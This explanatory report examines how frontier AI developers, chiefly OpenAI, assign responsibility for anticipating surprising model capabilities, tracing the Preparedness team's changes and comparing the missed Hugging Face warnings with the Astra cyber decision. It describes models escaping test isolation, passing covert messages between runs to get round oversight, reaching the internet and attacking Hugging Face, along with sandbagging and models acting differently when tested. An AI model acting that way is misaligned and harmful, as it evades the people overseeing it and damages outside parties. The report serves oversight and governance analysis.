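# Who inside an AI developer is responsible for anticipating surprising capabilities

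## What it means to own the anticipation of surprising capabilities

A capability surprise occurs when an AI model turns out to have an ability that the people responsible for it had not prepared for. In defence, the term also covers an adversary's unexpected abilities. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, face such surprises because their models can acquire skills that nobody set out to teach. Companies and governments have given the job of watching for those skills to very different people.

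In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous uses, so it released the model only to selected companies and software maintainers, who used it to repair their own systems.

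### Why a model's design does not reveal its abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Engineers choose the model's size, data and training procedure, but training sets its parameters, which are billions of numbers that no engineer writes by hand. As developers add parameters and computing power, the average prediction error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve that they can forecast fairly well. But because the loss is an average over all the text, and a skill such as breaking into a web browser affects a minute share of the predictions, the loss hardly changes when a model learns that skill.

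Researchers call a skill emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. They disagree about how sudden the change really is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the best-known objection, that the jump comes from the choice of score. Suppose a task counts as solved only if the model gets ten tokens in a row right. If it gets each token right with independent probability p, it solves the task with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 70 to 80 to 90 to 95 per cent, the share of solved tasks rises from about 3 to 11 to 35 to 60 per cent. Someone who tracks only solved tasks sees a jump even though the underlying skill rose gradually.

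This is of limited help to a forecaster, who still has to know beforehand which task to track and how good a model must be at it before the skill matters outside the laboratory. Jumps also appear on the smooth measure when researchers follow a single model through its training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines Pythia, a family of small open models, with ten random starting points for each size. On a simple repetition task, the probability that a model assigned to the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, although others of identical design did. At 160 million parameters and above, all ten models of each size learned it.

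The researchers traced the jump to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. When they copied the learned attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, that version showed most of the ability. Pythia models are far smaller than the models frontier developers sell, so the experiment is better evidence of how a skill can arrive abruptly than of how often this happens in the largest models.

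Researchers can forecast when a capability will appear in small systems, within limits. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes 466 training runs on toy problems, including some in which the researchers deliberately prevented the capability from appearing. Alarms that relied on a single signal failed on these look-alike runs, and a calibration fitted under one set of training conditions did not carry over to another.

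What a finished model can do depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out its best performance with prompts, tools and surrounding software. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the testing organisation METR in which changing the elicitation made far more difference on certain tasks than changing the model version. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. It also warns that models now more often tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A developer therefore has to find out by experiment what its model can do, and keep experimenting after launch.

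### Four jobs that may have four owners

Looking ahead means estimating what models will be able to do before anyone has trained or tested them. Capability forecasting attaches dates and probabilities to such estimates. Horizon scanning is a broader, systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Governments often assign it to a foresight unit, an office that studies possible futures to inform decisions. The Mythos case gives a sense of how accurate forecasts can be. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index, which mostly reflects skill at exploiting known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. A forecaster who had extended that trend would have expected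 this level of skill in roughly November instead of April.

Measuring means testing a model that exists. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, usually before release. A red team is a group that looks for harmful uses or failures before others find them. Testers have to keep replacing their tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes moving since 2023 from chat questions to hacking puzzles and then to simulated multi-step attacks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do. Some findings come only with use. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, points out that Mythos's most worrying behaviour emerged during monitored use inside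 Anthropic, after the company had introduced a 24-hour review that precedes wider internal deployment.

Escalating means passing a warning to someone with more authority to act on it. The warning normally goes up the reporting line, the chain of managers above a person or team. Some organisations add a second route, for instance to a board member, in case a manager in the chain blocks it.

Deciding means choosing what to do about the warning, and it depends on decision rights, meaning who may pause, restart, approve or release a model, and who may overrule them. Many developers try to settle part of the decision beforehand by publishing safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a pause. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. OpenAI applied a threshold in September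 2026, when it said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that field (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Measurement also informed Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at turning flaws into working attacks as a primary reason for the limit.

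A warning can get lost between these jobs. In a hypothetical case, a company is about to train a model that interprets photographs. A forecaster in its research group estimates a 60 per cent chance that the model will be able to name the street in an ordinary holiday picture, an ability that would be very useful to a stalker. She includes this in a memo with thirty other predictions. The evaluation team has a full schedule, and if it doesn't build a test for finding locations, nobody will follow up on her warning.

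Suppose the team does build a test. A tester runs the model without a map search and records a success rate of 15 per cent. She mentions in an appendix that a quick trial with the map search gave 70 per cent, but her summary gives only the lower figure, so her manager has no reason to escalate the result. If he does read the appendix, he still answers to the head of product, whose launch is nine days away, and the result is presented at the release meeting as "privacy findings, fixes under way". If the chair of the meeting asks what that means and gets a straight answer, she then discovers that the safety framework has no threshold for this ability and that nobody in the room has the authority to postpone the launch. In each case, somebody in the company knew about the ability, and each person did roughly what their job required.

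### Known surprises and surprising ones

The Defense Science Board (2009), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, distinguished two kinds of surprise in a way that applies well to AI. "Known" surprises are those that an organisation should have seen coming, because the evidence was clear, but did not adequately prepare for. "Surprising" surprises are those that it might have anticipated if they had not been buried among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities. In the board's view, the main failure in both cases is that people imagine the event but do not decide whether to act on it, or how much to do.

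Known surprises are few, and preparing for them is expensive. The person responsible for them needs a budget, the authority to move staff, and a deadline for working safeguards. More research into whether the capability will arrive adds little and may become a way to put off the expense. A senior executive who can delay a launch suits this job better than a gifted forecaster.

Buried possibilities are hard to sift, and a busy executive would do it badly because most flags will be false alarms. Suppose a list contains 200 conceivable abilities, one of which will become real within the year. A good screening process flags a true case 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a false one 5 per cent of the time. It will produce about ten false alarms for the one real case, so a given flag has roughly a one-in-twelve chance of being right. The owner of such a list needs broad knowledge, cheap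 ways to run a first test, and a manager who does not punish eleven wrong flags for each right one. The owner also needs a dependable route to the executive with the budget, because a possibility that survives the sifting has become a known one.

Mythos fits the known category better than its dramatic announcement suggests. The AI Security Institute had tracked the growth of models' hacking skill for three years. Mythos's level of skill came sooner than expected, but an owner can prepare for uncertain timing by having safeguards ready early.

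### Five placements

An organisation can put any of the four jobs in one of five places. The strengths and weaknesses below are hypotheses that actual cases may overturn.

A team inside research sees new models first and knows how to elicit their best performance, so it should be the first to notice signs of surprising capabilities. Its managers, however, gain standing by making models more capable. They may treat an alarming result as an achievement, or give the computing time meant for a tedious test to the next training run.

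A separate safety organisation has its own head and test schedule, and can report an unwelcome result without asking the research chief. But it depends on research staff to hand over models early enough for test results to affect decisions. Whoever decides the company's structure can also change the safety organisation's standing.

If the work sits in a policy arm, the staff doing it will know which ministries, industries and outside experts a new ability would affect, and can warn them quickly. But policy staff do not train models and are likely to be distant from the engineers. Colleagues and outsiders may also doubt their findings, suspecting that they serve the company's lobbying or publicity.

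A team that reports directly to the chief executive or the board can take its warnings straight to the people who decide. For much the same reason, the Defense Science Board wanted the management of surprise placed high enough to affect senior decisions. But a team under the chief executive depends heavily on the attention of one person, who also wants the launch to go ahead. A board can overrule the chief executive, but it rarely meets and mostly sees what managers choose to show it.

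An outside body, such as a government institute or an independent auditor, has no stake in the launch and can compare several companies' models. It is probably the hardest to silence. It is also likely to get access late and on the company's terms. Where rules are voluntary, it can advise against a release but cannot stop it.

Companies mix these arrangements. Researchers may measure capabilities while a board committee makes the decisions. In that case, the handover between them deserves more attention than where either responsibility is placed.

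### Questions to ask of every case

Five questions make cases from such different organisations comparable:

- Who saw the signal?
- Whom did they tell?
- How long did action take, counting from the first signal to the first change in what the organisation did?
- Who decided?
- Who could overrule that decision?

The last question matters even when no superior has used the power to overrule people, because those who expect to be overruled may not bother to raise an alarm.

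The most recent capability surprise shows how incomplete the answers can be. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, "promptly" by their own account, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how long they took to act. Their statement doesn't identify the people who decided or anyone who could have overruled them. An earlier public sign came in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described how Anthropic's researchers had used Mythos Preview to improve attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, without putting systems in use at risk. It is not known whether anyone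 treated that work as a warning.

Gaps like this one create selection bias in the evidence, because the visible cases differ systematically from the hidden ones. A warning that works early leaves little trace, since a team may alter a training plan or delay a launch by three weeks without announcing why. Failures that harm outsiders are much harder to keep quiet. After OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Few reporting systems exist that might reveal the quieter episodes. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

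Successes can also get more publicity than failures, because a company gains from a story in which its own testers caught a danger in time. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do. Epoch AI checked the public evidence and found a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but could not establish how much better the model was at finding them on a fixed budget.

Differences in openness make it harder to compare companies. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI adopted a policy of publishing reports of misbehaving models sooner, even before it has explained or fixed the behaviour, and released six such reports at once. A developer that does this will seem to have more failures than one that stays silent. The Defense Science Board's review had a related limit. It looked at surprises that had already happened and found that someone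 had foreseen nearly all of them, but it did not establish how many equally confident warnings were about events that never happened. Judging whether a warning deserved action at the time would also require a record of those false alarms, which organisations rarely publish.

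## OpenAI's Preparedness team and its changing place in the company, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has published rules for anticipating dangerous capabilities since 2023, so outsiders can compare the duties it assigned with what happened to the people who held them. The first rules made one named team responsible for forecasting these capabilities. The second set, in 2025, still used forecasts for some purposes but named no team to make them. Under both sets, the chief executive could release a model against his safety advisers' recommendation, and only the board could reverse his decision.

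### A team with forecasting in its brief

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023 and put Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, in charge. The team was to "track, evaluate, forecast and protect against" catastrophic risks from advanced models. In a talk that December, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) explained how its work differed from that of two existing teams. Safety Systems dealt with misuse of OpenAI's own products, and Superalignment with the danger that AI systems would themselves harm people. Preparedness was to study what malicious people could do with AI more generally, and how that would change over time. Madry argued that measuring finished models would not be enough. If OpenAI suddenly found a model doing something very bad, the harm might already be under way, and the company's security might be too weak to prevent the model's theft.

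OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out the Preparedness team's duties. The team had to grade each model from "low" to "critical" in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. It had to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. It also had to forecast how the grades would change, issue early warnings, and keep searching for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers nobody had yet listed. It had to report monthly to company leadership, the board and a new Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could ask the group to deal with it urgently.

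Under these rules, several obligations applied as soon as OpenAI expected a model to reach a given grade, because some safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a determined thief, take a long time to build. In the framework's worked example, the team discovers a much better way of prompting models, and its revised estimates put the next model at "critical" in cybersecurity within six months, when training ends. The team asks for urgent treatment. The advisory group and the chief executive accept the forecast, and training may not continue until safeguards can bring the remaining risk down to "high" or below. The example does not cover what would happen if the chief executive disagreed with the forecast.

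The Preparedness team ran a public contest to look for risks it had not anticipated, offering $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. Hundreds of people took part. The winning ideas included causing plane crashes through radio interference and tampering with the doses of patients' medicines. However, roughly 70 per cent of entrants emphasised AI's potential to make malicious people more persuasive, which was already one of the team's four risk categories.

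### A post that kept changing hands

In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to work on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, later quoted a former senior employee who found the move particularly alarming because Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role with any real power. That is one anonymous person's view, but it concerns whether colleagues listen to the person in the post, which no framework can determine.

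Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded Madry, and Tejal Patwardhan ran the team from day to day. In spring 2025 Candela also left the role, to become an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI. The public learned of the move in April from his LinkedIn page. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had brought all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and that several teams now shared the preparedness work. OpenAI had therefore already spread this work across teams once, more than a year before the better-known dispute of August 2026.

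OpenAI was closing neighbouring teams too. It had promised Superalignment a fifth of its computing power, but dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness team closed that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned and warned that no frontier developer was ready for AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He thought people were giving up individually. Preparedness also lost some of the help it had counted on, since the 2023 framework named Superalignment among the teams that would advise on risk levels and safeguards.

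In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, within Safety Systems, at $555,000 a year plus equity. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". The job was to reduce harms ranging from users' mental health problems to cyberattacks, a broader set than the framework's catastrophic risks. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and he held the role for about five months.

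### Who may stop a model

Scandinaro took over under a second set of rules, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Before a launch, staff run automated tests and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group. The group either asks for deeper investigation or decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report, and the group recommends whether to proceed. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, then approves or rejects the recommendation.

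| Question | Who answers it | Who can overrule the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover this model? | The Safety Advisory Group, in unclear cases | Company leadership, which may decide without the group |
| Has it crossed a threshold? | The Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | The Safety Advisory Group recommends an answer | Company leadership |
| Can the model go out? | The chief executive or his designee | The board |

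The testers can't stop anything on their own authority, but they can put a result into a report that the company must keep on file, and employees may ask for a summary of it. The advisory group can slow a launch by requesting more tests. Its influence depends heavily on the leadership, which appoints its chair and members for short terms and may act without it. OpenAI has said since the 2023 version that the group cannot "filibuster". That version also required leadership to consult the board about appointments to the group, but the newer one does not.

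The strongest restriction is the rule for "critical" capabilities, which requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate at that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that the 2025 document left those safeguards unspecified. OpenAI expected to update the rules before any model reached that level. But in August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

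Fortune (2025) reported the second framework as a loosening, saying that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions. The difference is smaller than that suggests, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a very capable model if its safeguards were good enough. A provision about competitors was a bigger change. If a rival releases a model with high or critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements, but it must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

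OpenAI's removals from the rules matter more for anticipating surprises. The 2025 framework does not mention the Preparedness team, and it drops the monthly report and the standing search for unknown unknowns. Reports are now tied to model launches, so senior managers have no regular occasion to hear about a possibility that doesn't involve a particular model. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that these criteria restrict the rules to specific, named things that might go wrong. Persuasion, the most popular subject among the contest entrants, did not meet the criteria, and OpenAI moved it to other policies.

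Such a filter is sensible because a company cannot run expensive tests for every danger somebody imagines. OpenAI also kept a second list of "research categories", which includes long-range autonomy and "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in a test than it could. The advisory group receives periodic reviews of these categories. Forecasts still matter because a model that OpenAI expects to reach "critical" needs extra protection during development, but no named team is responsible for making them.

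### The board's committee

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and oversees these decisions. It can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, its members included Altman, Madry and other managers whose work it would examine. That September Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and Altman was no longer a member. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit organisation that controls the commercial company.

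The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and went on to evaluate frontier models for the US government, so he is well placed to question a test result rather than accept a manager's summary of it. He is a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. He remains an adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

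The committee's usefulness depends partly on the information it receives. Under the 2023 rules, the board was to receive the team's monthly report and other documentation without having to ask. Under the 2025 rules, the committee is to have "visibility into processes" and can require further information from leadership. That power helps most when its members already suspect a problem.

### Legal responsibility

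OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Its section on responsibility for risk management names two companies but no individuals. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where the Irish company's directors also oversee the risks. The Head of Preparedness may propose changes to the document, as may the general counsel, the chief information security officer and several others. The legal department manages the updates.

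This identifies the company a regulator should pursue, but not whom an engineer should warn. The document refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment. OpenAI described that framework as still "the foundation" of its approach.

The legal document covers more risks than the 2025 framework. It applies to risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document also includes harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. OpenAI calls its method for handling manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

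### Safety moves into research

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, left. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis and reported to Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Agarwal, who chaired the advisory group in 2025, left the same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

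Chen explained the merger to staff in a memo obtained by Maxwell Zeff of Wired. He wrote that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. In a separate statement, he said that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics responded that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

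Chen argues that if the merger involves testers when a training run is planned, they can ask for safeguards while there is still time to build them. Critics worry about what happens when testers and researchers disagree. If a tester wants to stop a training run for a week and the researcher in charge refuses, their managers can take the matter to Glaese and then to Chen, but both of them are also responsible for getting models trained. Safety staff had no veto before the merger, but they have lost a head whose only job was safety and who could have argued against research as an equal.

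### Was the team disbanded?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and the site added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) on 18 August. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

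Despite the dispute, both accounts describe senior staff who are each responsible for a subject. OpenAI listed the subjects as cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, and said that all the leaders report to Jain, whom the spokesperson called head of safety. The Next Web also reported that Scandinaro was staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI, a narrower job than leading Preparedness.

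Whether these people still function as a team remains in dispute. The denial mentioned no head of preparedness between them and Jain, and OpenAI did not name the subject owners. The spokesperson's description is fair if they meet regularly, pool their findings and have someone who writes up the combined picture. If they only share a manager, the Financial Times was right in substance, even if OpenAI formally calls them a team.

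Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the reorganisation as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". It also reports one insider's worry that the company was not paying enough attention.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. This would move an important check from launch to training, when surprising abilities first appear. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside its offices (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).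 As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a finished replacement for its 2025 framework or announced anyone new to take overall responsibility for forecasting.

### One team or specialists beside the engineers

Specialists are better at measuring known dangers. A biologist can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work, and someone who sits with the engineers hears about a new training method before it appears in a report. The Next Web criticized the split but acknowledged that colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them. OpenAI already valued specialists in 2023, when its framework divided risks into categories partly so that experts in each field could design the tests.

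A single team is better placed to notice dangerous combinations of capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes a model that is skilled at hacking and can work alone for long periods, and so might disable the monitoring the company relies on to control every other risk. Separate specialists in cybersecurity and autonomy might each rate their own area as manageable without asking what the two abilities do together. A single team also makes it easier to know who is responsible. A former employee told Obsolete that safety work had been so compartmentalised that it was impossible to tell what the company had promised or "who was working on it". That complaint dates from April 2025, so it concerns the earlier arrangements.

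The events of summer 2026 do not settle the matter. OpenAI failed to monitor the model that attacked Hugging Face while Scandinaro still led a Preparedness team, so having a central team was evidently not enough to prevent that failure. OpenAI slowed work on Astra days after the team's reported break-up, but the specialists may well have been using tests that the team had designed, and OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

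OpenAI could also combine the two approaches. Specialists could run the tests for the three named subjects while a small central group kept the list of unlikely possibilities, looked for combinations and sent a monthly report to the board, much as Preparedness was supposed to do in 2023. The group would need a head whom the specialists could not ignore. Without such a group, a biologist who notices that a model has become alarmingly good at persuading people to reveal their passwords can tell Jain or the advisory group, but the published rules do not make it anyone's job to look for other unexpected capabilities.

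## Two warnings at OpenAI in summer 2026: one missed, one acted on

OpenAI's published rules work best for a model that is being prepared for launch. In the summer of 2026 the company had two warnings, only one of which was about such a model. From late May, some staff knew that models in training and testing were getting onto the internet without permission. The managers who could have acted on this did not hear about it, and in July the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. In August, tests suggested that an upcoming model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and OpenAI restricted work on it within a day.

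Mostly the same executives handled both warnings under the same framework, although OpenAI had reorganised its safety staff in between. That makes the two easier to compare than cases from different companies. But the Astra finding came sixteen days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, so the shock of the break-in may partly explain how OpenAI responded to the finding.

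### Fifty-four days

OpenAI intended its models to work in isolation, but they exploited weaknesses in a shared internal software service to leave one another messages and reach the internet. A research prototype that the company never planned to release did most of the damage, with a smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI gave dates for what its staff had noticed along the way.

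| Date | What staff knew | What they did | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw a model using the messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | No known response | |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to a hacking evaluation and found the messages | Advised that the evaluation need not stop | 32 |
| 5 July | Staff dealing with an outage found an intruder's account with control of the shared service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it | 8 |
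| 19 July | A security alert pointed to strange use of internal credentials | Began stopping the evaluations that day | 14 |

The models first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, 46 days after the first sighting, 14 days after the on-call decision and six days after the outage. OpenAI took 40 days from the first sighting to act if the repairs of 5 July count as action, or 54 days if only stopping the evaluations counts.

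OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June. A test of hacking skill produces traffic that looks like hacking, so they may have thought the alert showed the test working as intended. But they had also found models passing messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, which the test did not call for.

The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the messages or what they meant. They treated the incident as a security flaw, so they revoked credentials, closed the route the intruder had used and reported the flaw to the software's supplier. That was a reasonable fix for the problem they thought they had. Hacking evaluations restarted on 7 July, and the models were on the internet again the next day.

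Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI, a worried customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials they had found during their own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility the next day.

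### Warnings that did not meet

Some employees had also complained about the tests in general. Months before the break-in, two of them emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the report's account of the reply, which was that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees told The New York Times that no extra security measures followed.

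OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company took every safety report seriously and had dedicated channels for raising concerns. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, includes his response. It also cites employees who said that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved.

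OpenAI's findings support the two employees on the main point. The company already had software that checked a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts) for signs of misbehaviour. Staff used it on many training runs and on most internal coding work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that staff did not use it on the evaluations that led to the break-in.

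The emails reached people who could change the tests, but the published passages mention only a gap in monitoring and give no example of a model getting out. The team that saw forbidden internet access in May had such an example, but it did not reach the leaders who needed it. An executive who had seen both the emails and the example would have found it much harder to answer that the schedule came first. It is not known whether the emails or the May incident came earlier, or whether the same people were involved in both.

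Poor communication between researchers and security staff may explain what happened in May, but it does not explain June. That month, the on-call responders themselves found the messages, yet the leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of them eight days later. At least once, then, the information seems to have failed to move up through the incident response function itself.

Stuckey later wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". When Zeff asked why employees who knew had not told Stuckey and other executives, a spokesperson repeated that, in hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier. OpenAI conceded in its technical report of 26 August that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should" in a shorter account for general readers published the same day.

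Outsiders can check little of this history. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the incident without payment and received about 1,300 transcripts of the models' work. But their agreement with OpenAI covered only the models' behaviour, and nearly all of their data came from 7 to 13 July. All three missed signals fall outside those dates. Greenblatt (2026) lists OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation among the subjects they could not examine, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning, which a reader would need to understand the decision of 27 June.

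The Hugging Face case may not have been the only one that people noticed but did not pass on. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's models had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, in a similar way. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks, and OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters published its story. The reports do not establish that anyone knew before July, so the wiki episode is better evidence of slow disclosure than of another missed chance to prevent the break-in.

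### Astra and a line drawn in advance

OpenAI's framework defined "critical" hacking ability before the company tested Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

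In early August, a few days of tests and experts' assessments indicated that Astra was close to that line. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a critical level of ability. The next day it announced this conclusion and the steps it was taking. Staff had to pause any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and the company began monitoring every task in which the model acted as an agent. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

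OpenAI acted 26 days before it confirmed the rating. If it had waited, Astra would have spent most of August in an environment built for weaker models. A rule that applies when a company "cannot rule out" an ability causes more false alarms, but it suits an ability that can do harm during testing.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gives the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. Because the model might have seen that material in training, staff built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed browser flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In separate exercises led by experts, it broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and an operating system.

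The same document describes safeguards beyond the initial restriction to trusted testers. In a test where people tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also planted tempting targets around some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident. Sol, without the protections that customers' versions have, went after them in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, though a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

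OpenAI judged these protections sufficient for release under its 2025 framework. That framework did not specify the safeguards for critical models, so outsiders have no written standard to check the judgement against. The company also has not named the person who made the August decision or confirmed that it took the usual route from the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive.

### What the first warning lacked

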